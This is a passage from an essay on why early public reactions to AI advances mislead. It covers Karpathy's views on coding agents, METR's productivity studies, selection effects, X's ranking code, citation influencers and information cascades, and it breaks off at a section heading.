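| May 2026 | Anthropic | The next few years of language models will be "especially formative" |

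Karpathy's change of mind about coding seems mostly to follow the evidence. He described a change in his working habits, and others noticed the same jump. The programmer's diary *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* also dates a great improvement to December and January, and puts AI's share of the coding effort at 20% in August and about 60% afterwards. Epoch AI examined 7,524 code changes in OpenAI's public Codex repository from April 2025 to June 2026. It found that a small but growing share of contributors' days produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, though these time estimates are rough because AI models made them. Karpathy joined Anthropic months after he changed his mind, so his job there can't explain the change.

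His wording changed more than his views did. In October he used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern, as Willison (2025) pointed out at the time, but in February he meant a coding tool. His claim that agents "basically didn't work" before December also seems inconsistent with his daily use of them in October. In January he still complained that they bloated code and built on wrong assumptions. Someone who read only "slop" and "basically work" would think he had reversed himself completely.

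### Seeing the successes first

A demonstration usually shows what a system can do before anyone learns how often it fails. People immediately shared screenshots of Moltbook's strangest posts, but it took a security researcher several days to find out who could have written them. Until then, observers had only the evidence that favoured a strong reaction.

They could still have asked how surprising the posts would be if nothing new were happening. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that he wasn't surprised. Language models are trained on Reddit and science fiction about AI, so a model told to post on a site like Reddit will produce Reddit comments with science-fiction themes. Ordinary models would generate a bot religion under those conditions, so its appearance isn't evidence of independent purpose.

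Striking failures mislead sceptics in the same way. Karpathy gave his October interview within a day or two of releasing nanochat, when the agents' blunders were fresh in his mind. After the Moltbook revelations, Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) wrote in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* that "Everything about Moltbook is hype". They were right that one person could register many agents and that humans could pose as agents. But the agents did have access to their owners' computers, and the security risk was real. The programmer Simon Willison called most of the content "complete slop" and also called the site the most interesting place on the internet, and both could be true.

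### Misjudging one's own speed

Many people react to a new model by saying it makes them much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how well people can judge this. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

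Before the study, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A task that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken about 48. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with the 34 economists predicting a 39% saving and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

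The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged how much AI contributed. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing the output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

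Willison suspected that the tools take a long time to learn, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had used it. They saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though that doesn't rule out gains from longer practice. They also warned against generalising from large, mature projects that the developers knew well. The slowdown was worse on the tasks developers knew best, which fits Karpathy's experience that agents helped him with unfamiliar Rust and got in his way on code he understood.

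METR's follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the newcomers' by 4%. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for newcomers, so both included zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Keen AI users declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also put people off.

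METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. They reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The two gains can differ because the extra tasks people finish may not be worth much. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. This is a reason to be cautious about Karpathy's remark, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, that the best users "peak a lot more than 10x", although he was talking about speed.

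Sceptics rely on self-assessment too. Karpathy based neither his "not net useful" judgment nor his later praise on measurements. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their estimates, but METR acknowledges that they may have overcorrected. People who fear that AI will soon automate AI research often start from programmers' reports of huge gains, so any error in those reports affects their conclusions.

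### Who posts and who stays silent

Even if everyone's judgments were right on average, the public would still see a distorted picture, because the reactions people see are not a fair sample of the reactions people had. This kind of distortion is called a *selection effect*.

Suppose 50 researchers try a new model and only the most impressed one posts. Their impressions are correct on average, with independent errors that follow the same bell curve. Each researcher has a 2.3% chance of overrating the model by more than two standard deviations, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.977^50, or about 68%. On average, the most impressed researcher overrates the model by about 2.25 standard deviations. The figure is 1.54 with ten researchers and 3.24 with a thousand.

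If the model deserves 5 out of 10 and the standard deviation of the scores is 1.5 points, the most impressed of the 50 researchers will on average give it about 8.4, and the least impressed about 1.6. When both of them post, the public sees a fierce dispute between experts, even though most of the 50 privately think the model is middling and none of them is dishonest or biased. The most frightened person in a group is just as unrepresentative.

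Real impressions aren't independent, because people see the same screenshots and so share some errors. If shared errors account for half the variance, the most impressed person's expected distance from the truth falls to about 1.6 standard deviations. But then the whole group may be wrong in the same direction, and hearing from the silent members wouldn't correct that.

Selection also affects what a single researcher posts. Someone who looks at fifty new things and posts about the best one will tend to overrate it, for the same reason. Karpathy called Moltbook the "most incredible" thing of its kind he had seen recently, which by definition puts it at the top of a list. In METR's follow-up trial, selection worked in the other direction, because the missing developers were the enthusiasts.

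### What people gain by exaggerating

Employees of AI companies often hold shares in them, so expressing optimism about the technology can make them richer. Someone who resigns and forgoes equity, as Jacob Coxon did, no longer has that motive, but may still care about an audience or a reputation.

Publicity alone can push honest forecasters towards extremes. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled forecasters who all have the same information but whose employers value the publicity of having been right. In a group of 100 forecasters who all know there is a 5% chance of recession, one of those who get it right, picked at random, might win all the publicity. If everyone predicts growth, each has a 0.95% chance of winning. A lone forecaster who predicts recession has a 5% chance. Others will therefore switch until five predict recession, when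 everyone's chance is 1%. Those five sound convinced that a recession is coming, but they believe the chance is 5%, as the other 95 do.

In a long-running survey of US growth forecasts, Laster and colleagues found that forecasters at independent firms, which gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus. These forecasters could have excellent judgment and still make bold predictions, unlike Denrell and Fang's bold forecasters, who had poor judgment. The incentive to be bold is probably stronger on social media, because people get attention there before anyone knows who was right.

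Sceptics also have audiences to keep. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Ed Zitron has built a following by arguing that OpenAI will never turn a profit and will collapse within a few years. He may be right, but he would lose more by changing his mind than a reader would. Muldowney and colleagues ended their piece on Moltbook by advertising their book, *The AI Con*. Among those who raised concerns, the head of an AI governance company told Huamani that the biggest worry was agents without proper boundaries. Wiz, a security company, had a motive to find security holes, but that hardly matters because Moltbook could check the ones it found and fix them.

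People may also be more careful because they want to protect their reputations. Karpathy's critics challenged him within hours, and he answered them the same day. A researcher who expects that kind of scrutiny has a reason to put caveats in the first post.

### When enthusiasm is informative

Excitement can still be informative. Someone who is rarely impressed may convey a good deal by being impressed with a system they have used, just as a warning from the careful forecaster of economic shocks was more informative than one from the reckless forecaster. Likewise, a critic who has dismissed every release adds little by dismissing the next.

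Karpathy only partly fits the description of someone hard to please. In the interview that supposedly burst the bubble, he called advances "incredible" several times, so the word means less from him than from a more reserved person. His move from 20% to 80% agent use is better evidence, because he had to live with the code if he was wrong. In March he let an agent work unsupervised for two days on the training code of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which he said cut a larger model's training time by 11%, according to Roytburg. In October he had said that agents were bad at this sort of novel work.

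He had much less evidence for his enthusiasm about Moltbook than for his verdict on coding agents. The site was a few days old at most, and he couldn't tell which posts came from agents. He had used coding agents for weeks before judging them, on work he could inspect line by line, so readers had good reason to give that verdict more weight.

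## How a few names gain reach and credibility

When Andrej Karpathy calls something incredible, many more people read it than would read the same words from an unknown programmer, and those who read it are probably more inclined to believe it. *Reach* is how many people see a statement, and *credibility* is how readily they accept it. The two multiply. If a famous researcher's post gets a hundred times as many readers, and each reader is twice as likely to accept it, the post persuades two hundred times as many people. (The numbers are invented.)

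Reach can distort opinion even if readers ignore names and judge every post on its content. Someone who saw Weil's post about the ten Erdős problems but not Bloom's reply had nothing to compare it with. Credibility is harder to measure, because researchers have to show people the same work under different names.

### Why AI researchers gather on X

Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* describes X as the place where the people who make AI news debate it, explain it and sometimes break it before other media catch up. AI enthusiasts are a tiny part of X's audience, though, and X has fewer daily mobile users than Threads, Meta's rival service. Axios puts the January 2026 figures at 125 million for X and 141.5 million for Threads.

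AI researchers gather on X mostly for historical reasons. They already had an influential community there when Elon Musk bought the site, then called Twitter, in 2022. The purchase closed about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the people who took part in the race that followed were already reading one another there. A researcher who left would lose an audience and a source of news, so each has a reason to stay as long as the others do. Newcomers have the same reason to join. Researchers at Chinese AI companies now use X to reach readers abroad, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026.

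Journalists read X too, so posts from this small community can reach people who never use the platform. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, which had over 100 million views when Axios reported on it, helped set off wider news coverage of AI's dangers. Having everyone on one platform also helps with corrections. Bloom could answer Weil almost at once and in front of much the same audience.

### How X's feed chooses posts

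People who open X see the "For You" feed unless they switch to the feed that shows only accounts they follow, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. X has published parts of the software behind "For You" several times since 2023. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the August 2026 release was much fuller than earlier ones and included the working values of the ranking weights.

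X (2026) explains the process in a guide to the May version of the code. The software first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and adds posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It removes duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. A neural network then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

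score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The feed shows the posts with the highest scores. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. The software then multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75.

Suppose a reader follows a famous researcher who posts a bold claim about a new model. The network predicts a 10% chance that the reader will like the post, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.5% chance that the reader will copy the link. These probabilities are invented, but the weights applied to them are real, and they give a score of 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25. A stranger posts a careful correction, with chances of 4%, 0.4% and 0.1%. It scores 0.06, which the discount for strangers reduces to 0.045, less than a fifth of the claim's score. None of the predicted actions concerns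 whether a post is true. A false post that experts feel compelled to correct may even score well for them, because the network predicts that they will reply.

Fame helps a post mainly through the author's followers. Karpathy's original posts can enter each of his followers' feeds without the discount, and will probably also get higher predicted probabilities of engagement for readers who have often engaged with him. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 for their original posts, so AI researchers who all follow one another will tend to see one another's views first.

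Earlier versions of the code rewarded status more directly. In 2023 the software boosted authors who had paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that those multipliers had been removed or no longer ran in the September 2025 version. The ranking model still received the author's checkmark status, along with a reputation score from 0 to 100 based on who follows whom. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell how much either input affected the ranking, because the released code didn't include the model.

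Some rules work against prominent accounts. An author's second post in the same feed keeps only 62.5% of its score, and the third about 44%. The August code could also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. X keeps changing these details. Mick, a user who follows the releases, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the limit for similar help was 50,000 followers and a like was worth 0.708. Mick also thinks X has probably begun to withhold the reply points from posts that fish for replies.

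### Who gets the exposure

The code can't show how much attention prominent accounts end up with, so researchers have compared what people see. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used data on 806 American Twitter users from February 2023. For each user, the data included both the feed the algorithm chose and the feed that newest-first order would have produced at the same moment. Most of the results came from a politically balanced group of 376.

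The algorithm showed this group about 11,800 different accounts, while the newest-first feeds contained 22,900. Efstratiou and colleagues calculated how concentrated the exposure was, on a scale from 0 (every account reaches equally many users) to 1 (one account gets all the exposure). The algorithm raised concentration from 0.24 to 0.46. Musk was probably the main cause, since his posts reached 179 of the 376 users through the algorithm and 94 without it.

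Accounts with more followers reached more people, as they do in any feed, but the algorithm did not add to that advantage. The accounts that gained from it were those that posted more agitating material and those that Musk had replied to or retweeted. A reply or retweet from Musk was associated with about four extra viewers per thousand users. This is only a correlation, and Musk may have been replying to accounts that were already growing. But it suggests that a very prominent person can give others some extra reach, as Musk may have done for Karpathy during the Moltbook affair.

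News organisations reached fewer of the 376 users through the algorithm: the Associated Press reached 40 fewer and Reuters 27 fewer. In a randomised experiment later in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 American X users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. They found that the algorithm promoted political activists and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). Both studies concern politics, and X has rewritten its feed since then. If AI news works similarly, a researcher's excited first reaction has an advantage over an article by a reporter who spends two days checking it.

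Comparing posts with identical text would be more convincing, and Bluesky, a smaller network, makes this possible because anyone can run a feed there and different accounts often post the same words. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) collected 64,853 sets of identical posts, written within two hours of one another and candidates for the same feed at the same moment. In a third of the sets, one copy made the feed's top 50 and another didn't.

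When a feed ranked an author it had never shown against one it had shown before, the new author ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when the new author had more followers, they ranked lower 74% of the time. A history on the particular feed therefore helped more than general popularity, and authors who are already visible there tend to remain visible.

Most of the texts were headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, and some feeds may accept posts only from approved accounts. Wang and Singhal acknowledge that they couldn't see how most of the feeds work. Still, their result is about reach alone, because readers couldn't judge copies they never saw, however fair-minded they were.

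### Digg's thousand accounts

Some services deliberately rank news by how much attention prominent people give it. Digg, a link-sharing site from the early days of social media, returned in May 2026 as an AI news aggregator. It had relaunched earlier that year but gone offline two months later, according to disassociated's *Social news aggregator digg returns as AI and social media news aggregator* (2026).

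The new Digg follows about 1,000 people it considers thoughtful voices on AI and ranks what they are reading for everyone else. The list includes Karpathy, Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as professors, investors and reporters, according to Developments Today's *Digg is back with a smaller, sharper mission*. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that Digg built the list from how accounts on X are connected, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is at the top.

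This turns existing prominence into more visibility. Researchers get onto the list by being well connected on X, and whatever they read then rises on Digg, where more people see and discuss it. Some of those people will start following the researchers, who become better connected still. The strength of this loop depends on how many people use Digg and how often Digg redraws the list. Even without the loop, a paper that interests fifty people on the list would presumably outrank one that interests five thousand specialists who aren't on it.

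There is a reasonable case for Digg's approach. Its founder, Kevin Rose, calls AI the "noisiest, fastest-moving space on the internet", and a reader with ten minutes a day probably learns more from what these thousand people read than from whatever is most popular. A closed list is also harder to flood with fake accounts than an open vote, which matters after Moltbook. But people on the list also pay attention to claims they don't believe. If a hundred of them are refuting a false claim, it could rank above a true one that few of them have noticed.

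### Two influencers and 8,000 papers

Citations give a rough measure of the attention a scientific paper receives. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two people who regularly share new AI papers with large audiences on X, Aran Komatsuzaki and a user known as AK. The study covers over 8,000 papers and tweets from December 2018 to October 2023.

Weissburg and colleagues matched each shared paper with one that neither influencer had shared. Both papers had to come from the same conference or journal in the same year and have a similar number of authors, of similar standing. From the candidates, a computer picked the pairs whose titles and abstracts were closest in meaning. The researchers summarise the result as median citations two to three times higher for the shared papers. The medians were 24 against 14 for papers AK shared (1.7 times) and 31 against 12 for papers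 Komatsuzaki shared (2.6 times).

The influencers may, however, just pick better papers. They can't have been picking papers that were already highly cited, since they shared half of them within a day of release and 95% within a week. But they could see which papers came with an impressive demonstration or useful software, and matching on conference, authors and topic doesn't account for that.

Weissburg and colleagues tried to address this by comparing conference reviewers' scores. They found scores for both papers in 939 of 7,222 pairs, and the shared papers had not scored significantly higher. This is evidence against a large difference in quality as judged by reviewers. But reviewers mostly look for soundness and novelty, while other researchers cite what they can use, so a paper that introduces a useful dataset might get average scores and hundreds of citations.

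Their causal estimate has the same weakness. Before any adjustment for hidden differences, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. Weissburg and colleagues then subtracted the shared papers' advantage in review scores:

effect of sharing = advantage in citations − advantage in review scores

The estimates shrank but stayed above zero. They are accurate only if a paper's hidden merits raise its citations and review scores equally. Suppose sharing has no effect, but the influencers favour useful papers, which are 10 percentage points more likely to be highly cited and 2 points more likely to get high review scores. The estimated effect of the tweets would then be 8 points, the difference between the two.

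Matching therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that influencers pick papers that would have been cited more anyway. An influencer could settle this by choosing suitable papers and sharing a random selection of them. Weissburg and colleagues cite two randomised trials of tweets about research, by Tonia and colleagues (2016) and Branch and colleagues (2023), and neither found a significant rise in citations. Weissburg and colleagues argue that their case differs because AI researchers use X more than scientists in the fields studied before, and because AK and Komatsuzaki have far more followers than the accounts in earlier work. That is plausible, and sharing probably does bring AI papers some extra citations, but perhaps a good deal fewer than the raw medians suggest.

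### Songs and papers with a head start

The ideal way to separate merit from early luck would be to run history several times and see whether the same things become popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, often known as the Music Lab experiment. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

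Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the songs that did best among visitors who saw no counts rarely did badly in the other worlds, and the worst rarely did well. The rest could end up almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among the visitors who saw no counts, first in one of the other worlds and 40th in another. Both effects of the counts were stronger when the website also listed the songs in order of popularity, as a social media feed roughly does.

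These counts seem to have increased songs' reach, not their credibility. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the data, separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. Popularity affected which songs people tried, but once they had listened, it made no real difference to whether they downloaded the song. If first reactions worked like this, the damage would be limited, since people who looked at the evidence would still judge it for themselves. But most people can't judge a mathematical proof by reading it the way they can judge a song by listening to it.

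*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, September 2026) adapted the design for AI agents choosing what to read. Each of 1,000 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, received the titles and abstracts, without author names, of the 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. The agents could choose any number of papers to read in full. Half chose independently, and the other half saw how many earlier agents in their own community of 100 had picked each paper.

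| | Choosing independently | Seeing earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen by at least one agent | 90 | 73 |
| Average papers per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers that made up 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The agents who saw earlier choices therefore left 41 of the 114 papers unchosen, compared with 24 for the independent agents. They made fewer choices, but this was only part of the reason. When Chupilkin randomly discarded choices until every community had the same number, the communities that saw earlier choices still concentrated more on their favourites. Both groups had much the same favourites.

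A second experiment tested the effect of a lucky start. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal and set up 20 new communities of ten agents. In each community, ten of the papers, chosen at random, started with five fake selections, and the other ten started with none. Agents chose a paper 60.00% of the time when it had this head start and 14.45% of the time when it didn't. Because every paper had the head start in some communities and not in others, the difference of about 46 percentage points can't be due to the papers' quality.

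The size of this effect probably doesn't carry over to people. All the agents ran the same model, so they were likely to react to the numbers in the same way, and five selections stand out when nearly every other paper has none. Part of the gap may also come from papers without a head start losing readers to those that had one. But people increasingly rely on AI agents to search the literature, and these agents can see citation and download counts. A paper that one famous person happens to mention on its first day could therefore gain an advantage with AI agents too.

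People may eventually correct a false start. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings in a later version of Music Lab. Many songs that had only seemed popular became popular, but some of the best songs rose again. That recovery took thousands more visitors. Most people who read a first reaction do so in its first day or two, so a similar correction may come too late for them.

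### The same work under different names

To measure how a name affects credibility, researchers have to hold the content fixed and change the name. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper coauthored by the economists Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. A journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and Huber and colleagues varied which author's name they saw.

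The paper reached more reviewers under Smith's name than under Inoua's. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of the researchers agreed to review it, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. This difference could have biased the rest of the experiment, since people who agree to review a Nobel laureate's paper may be more favourable to begin with. Huber and colleagues therefore sent some invitations without a name. They randomly divided the reviewers who accepted these into three groups, and showed one group the paper under Smith's name, one under Inoua's and one without a name.

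Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. The text was the same each time, so the name must have changed the recommendation of at least 42 in every 100 reviewers. Showing Inoua's unknown name was worse for the paper than showing none. The reviewers were specialists who had agreed to read the whole paper and write a report on it, yet the author's name seems to have mattered about as much as anything in the text.

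Nobel laureates write better papers on average, so a reviewer who is unsure about a paper can reasonably take the author's name into account. But the journal had asked for the reviewers' independent impressions of this paper, and would have known the author's name anyway. An editor who received three favourable reports on Smith's paper would have taken them as three judgments of its content, when each partly reflected Smith's reputation. The experiment involved only one paper and one pair of authors, who differ in age and background as well as in fame. The gap would probably be smaller between a well-known researcher and a moderately known one.

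*Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011) covers a larger number of documents. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a mostly volunteer body that sets technical standards for the internet, announces new proposals by email. For a time, the announcements replaced authors' names with "et al." when unusually many proposals came in. Whether readers saw a name therefore depended on the number of proposals, not on the quality of that author's proposal. This allowed Simcoe and Waguespack to compare how much well-known and lesser-known authors lost when their names were left out.

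They concluded that names could explain up to three-quarters of the difference between the two groups' success in getting proposals published. The rest presumably reflects differences in the proposals, or advantages that don't depend on the announcement. Proposals from well-known authors also attracted more discussion on the group's email lists, which may have helped the authors improve them.

This study provides less evidence than Huber and colleagues' experiment about how people judge identical content, because no proposal went out both with and without its authors' names, and people who skipped an announcement never judged the proposal. Names may have mattered mostly by influencing which proposals people read. In support of this, the effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed an initial screening and received closer scrutiny than usual.

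Scrutiny removed the effect among engineers but not among the finance reviewers, perhaps because engineers can more easily agree on whether a protocol will work than reviewers can on whether a paper is important enough to publish. The screened proposals also had many readers who argued with one another, whereas each reviewer worked alone. If so, names should matter least for claims that people can test and discuss. They should matter most for judgments of significance, such as whether a new model changes everything, and first reactions are largely judgments of this kind.

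A post on X also gives readers much less to judge by than a full paper does. With only a sentence or two to read, they have to rely more on the author's name. That can be sensible if they can tell from the name what the author is in a position to know, as they could with Bloom in the Erdős affair.

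## How copying an early voice can stop a group from learning

People who accept a claim because of the author's name often pass it on, and the next reader then sees two people who seem to believe it. Banerjee's *A simple model of herd behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) showed that sensible people can settle on the wrong answer even when they have plenty of evidence between them, because copying is each person's best choice and hides what that person knows.

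### Ann, Bob and Carol

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the simplest version of the theory with characters called Ann, Bob and Carol. This version has two possible states of the world, equally likely at the start. Suppose a company announces that its new AI tool can find serious errors in scientific papers, and the claim is either true or false. People take turns judging it. Each person first tries the tool in private and gets a result, which economists call a *private signal*, that points to the truth 70% of the time, with errors independent of everyone else's. Each then posts a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, wanting only to be right. Later people can see these posts but not the test results.

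The calculation is easiest in odds. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A good test result has a 70% chance if the company's claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 70/30, or about 2.33. A good result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio, and a bad result divides them by it. Someone who starts at even odds and gets a good result therefore moves to about 2.33 to 1 in favour of the claim.

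Ann goes first and has only her own test, so her thumb shows exactly how it went. Bob can therefore use Ann's test as well as his own. If they agree, he posts the same thumb as Ann. If they conflict, they cancel out, and he tosses a coin. Carol then sees one of these combinations:

| What Carol sees | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Two thumbs up | 59.5% | 19.5% |
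| One of each | 21% | 21% |
| Two thumbs down | 19.5% | 59.5% |

Two thumbs up are about 3.05 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If Carol's own test went badly, she divides 3.05 by 2.33, which leaves 1.31 to 1 in favour of the claim, so she posts a thumbs-up despite her own evidence. She would also have posted one if her test had gone well, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing about her test from her thumbs-up. That leaves him in the same position as Carol, so he copies too, and so does everyone after him. Carol is the first person in an *information cascade*, because her best choice doesn't depend on her own test result.

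If Ann and Bob disagree, their tests cancel out and Carol is in the same position Ann was. Each pair therefore has a 59.5% chance of starting a correct cascade and a 19.5% chance of starting a wrong one. Otherwise, the next pair starts afresh. About 25% of groups eventually end in a wrong cascade, since 19.5/(59.5 + 19.5) ≈ 0.25. For tests of accuracy *p*, the chance that a group eventually ends in a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

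A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, and watching predecessors, however many, lowers that by only about five percentage points. If people could see one another's test results, a large group would almost certainly find the right answer. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten people take their turns without starting one is about 1 in 2,400. The group's verdict depends heavily on the order in which the evidence arrives. Everyone ends up approving of the tool if the first four tests are good, good, bad, bad, but rejecting it if they are bad, bad, good, good.

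Everyone in this example reasons correctly. Carol has a 57% chance of being right if she copies and a 43% chance if she goes by her own test. But when she copies, the people after her don't learn her test result, which would have helped them.

Banerjee's version has a continuous range of possible answers, and only the exact answer earns anything. Some people have no signal. Others have one that is either exactly right or worthless, but they don't know which. An earlier person's answer might be exactly right, so copying it beats choosing a number close to it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch pointed out that people herd on wrong answers in this model because near misses earn nothing. That assumption is reasonable for guessing which research method will win, but poor for estimating how much faster a tool makes programmers.

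### When a famous researcher goes first

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that a famous researcher speaks first and is right 80% of the time, while each follower's own test is right 65% of the time. The researcher says the company's claim is true, which puts the odds at 4 to 1 in its favour. A follower whose own test points the other way divides these odds by 65/35, or 1.86, which leaves about 2.15 to 1 in favour of the claim, so that follower copies the researcher. Everyone else does too. However many people follow, the group is right only when the researcher is, which is 80% of the time.

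If 101 such followers judged independently and took a majority vote, they would be right about 99.9% of the time. Seven would be enough to match the researcher's 80%. Together, the followers know much more than the researcher, but when they copy the researcher instead of judging for themselves, nobody finds out what they know.

The first speaker needs only a slight advantage to have this effect. Suppose everyone else is right 70% of the time and the first speaker 71%. The second person copies the first, and the group stays at 71%. If the first speaker is right only 69% of the time, the second person trusts their own test when the two conflict, so later speakers can infer two test results from the first two posts instead of one. The group then ends up right about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that later speakers benefit from a slightly less accurate first speaker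 when each test has only two possible results and everyone after the first speaker is equally accurate.

Followers also have to know how accurate the researcher is. If they believe the researcher is right 80% of the time but the true figure is 65%, they will copy just as readily, and the whole group will do no better than one follower working alone. This is a serious risk because people tend to overrate experts, as did the students who predicted the results of McKenzie and colleagues' study.

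Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that the best-informed person often chooses to go first because they have the least to gain from waiting to see what others do. That may be true of farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop, but on social media people also post early because they have an audience waiting or are very sure of themselves. Karpathy first posted about Moltbook before anyone could have known who was writing there.

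One remedy is to let the most senior person speak last. The Talmud describes judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voting in reverse order of seniority. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar. Junior judges can't copy a senior colleague who hasn't voted yet, and the senior colleague still hears their views. Nobody can impose this order on X, but a company or research group discussing a new result could easily adopt it.

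### What people do in experiments

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published an early test of the theory, *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They used two urns, each containing mostly a different kind of ball, and didn't tell participants which one they were drawing from. Each participant drew a ball in private and then guessed the urn aloud, and the experimenters paid for correct guesses. When early guesses favored one urn strongly enough that copying was the best choice, cascades usually formed, sometimes on the wrong urn.

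People also seem to copy like this when more than a few dollars is at stake. The 2021 survey cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. An earlier refusal might mean that a doctor saw something wrong with the kidney, or only that it was a poor match for the earlier patient. In another experiment, professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices even though their own signals pointed the other way.

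But *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled many such experiments and found that people copied too little. It covered 13 experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. When the best choice was to follow others against their own signal, participants chose wrongly more often than not. On average, they abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds would have justified it. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker put their earnings when they should have followed others at 53% of what was possible, hardly more than they would have made by guessing.

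Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, showed that Weizsäcker's method exaggerates how often people fail to follow others when they should. Weizsäcker had estimated how good each choice was partly from the balls that people happened to draw, even though participants knew the true proportions in the urns. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tested the method on simulated players who, by design, understood the evidence correctly but sometimes chose at random. In one simulation, the players made the best choice 88% of the time when they should have followed others, but the method gave a figure of 61%.

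They then repeated the analysis with the true proportions, on a dataset that was about 95% the same. People still followed others too rarely, though by much less. They started following others once the chance that their own signal was wrong reached about 61%, instead of the 68% Weizsäcker had found. When they should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time and earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid. People do seem reluctant to copy others, but only moderately.

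### How people can copy too little and still form a cascade

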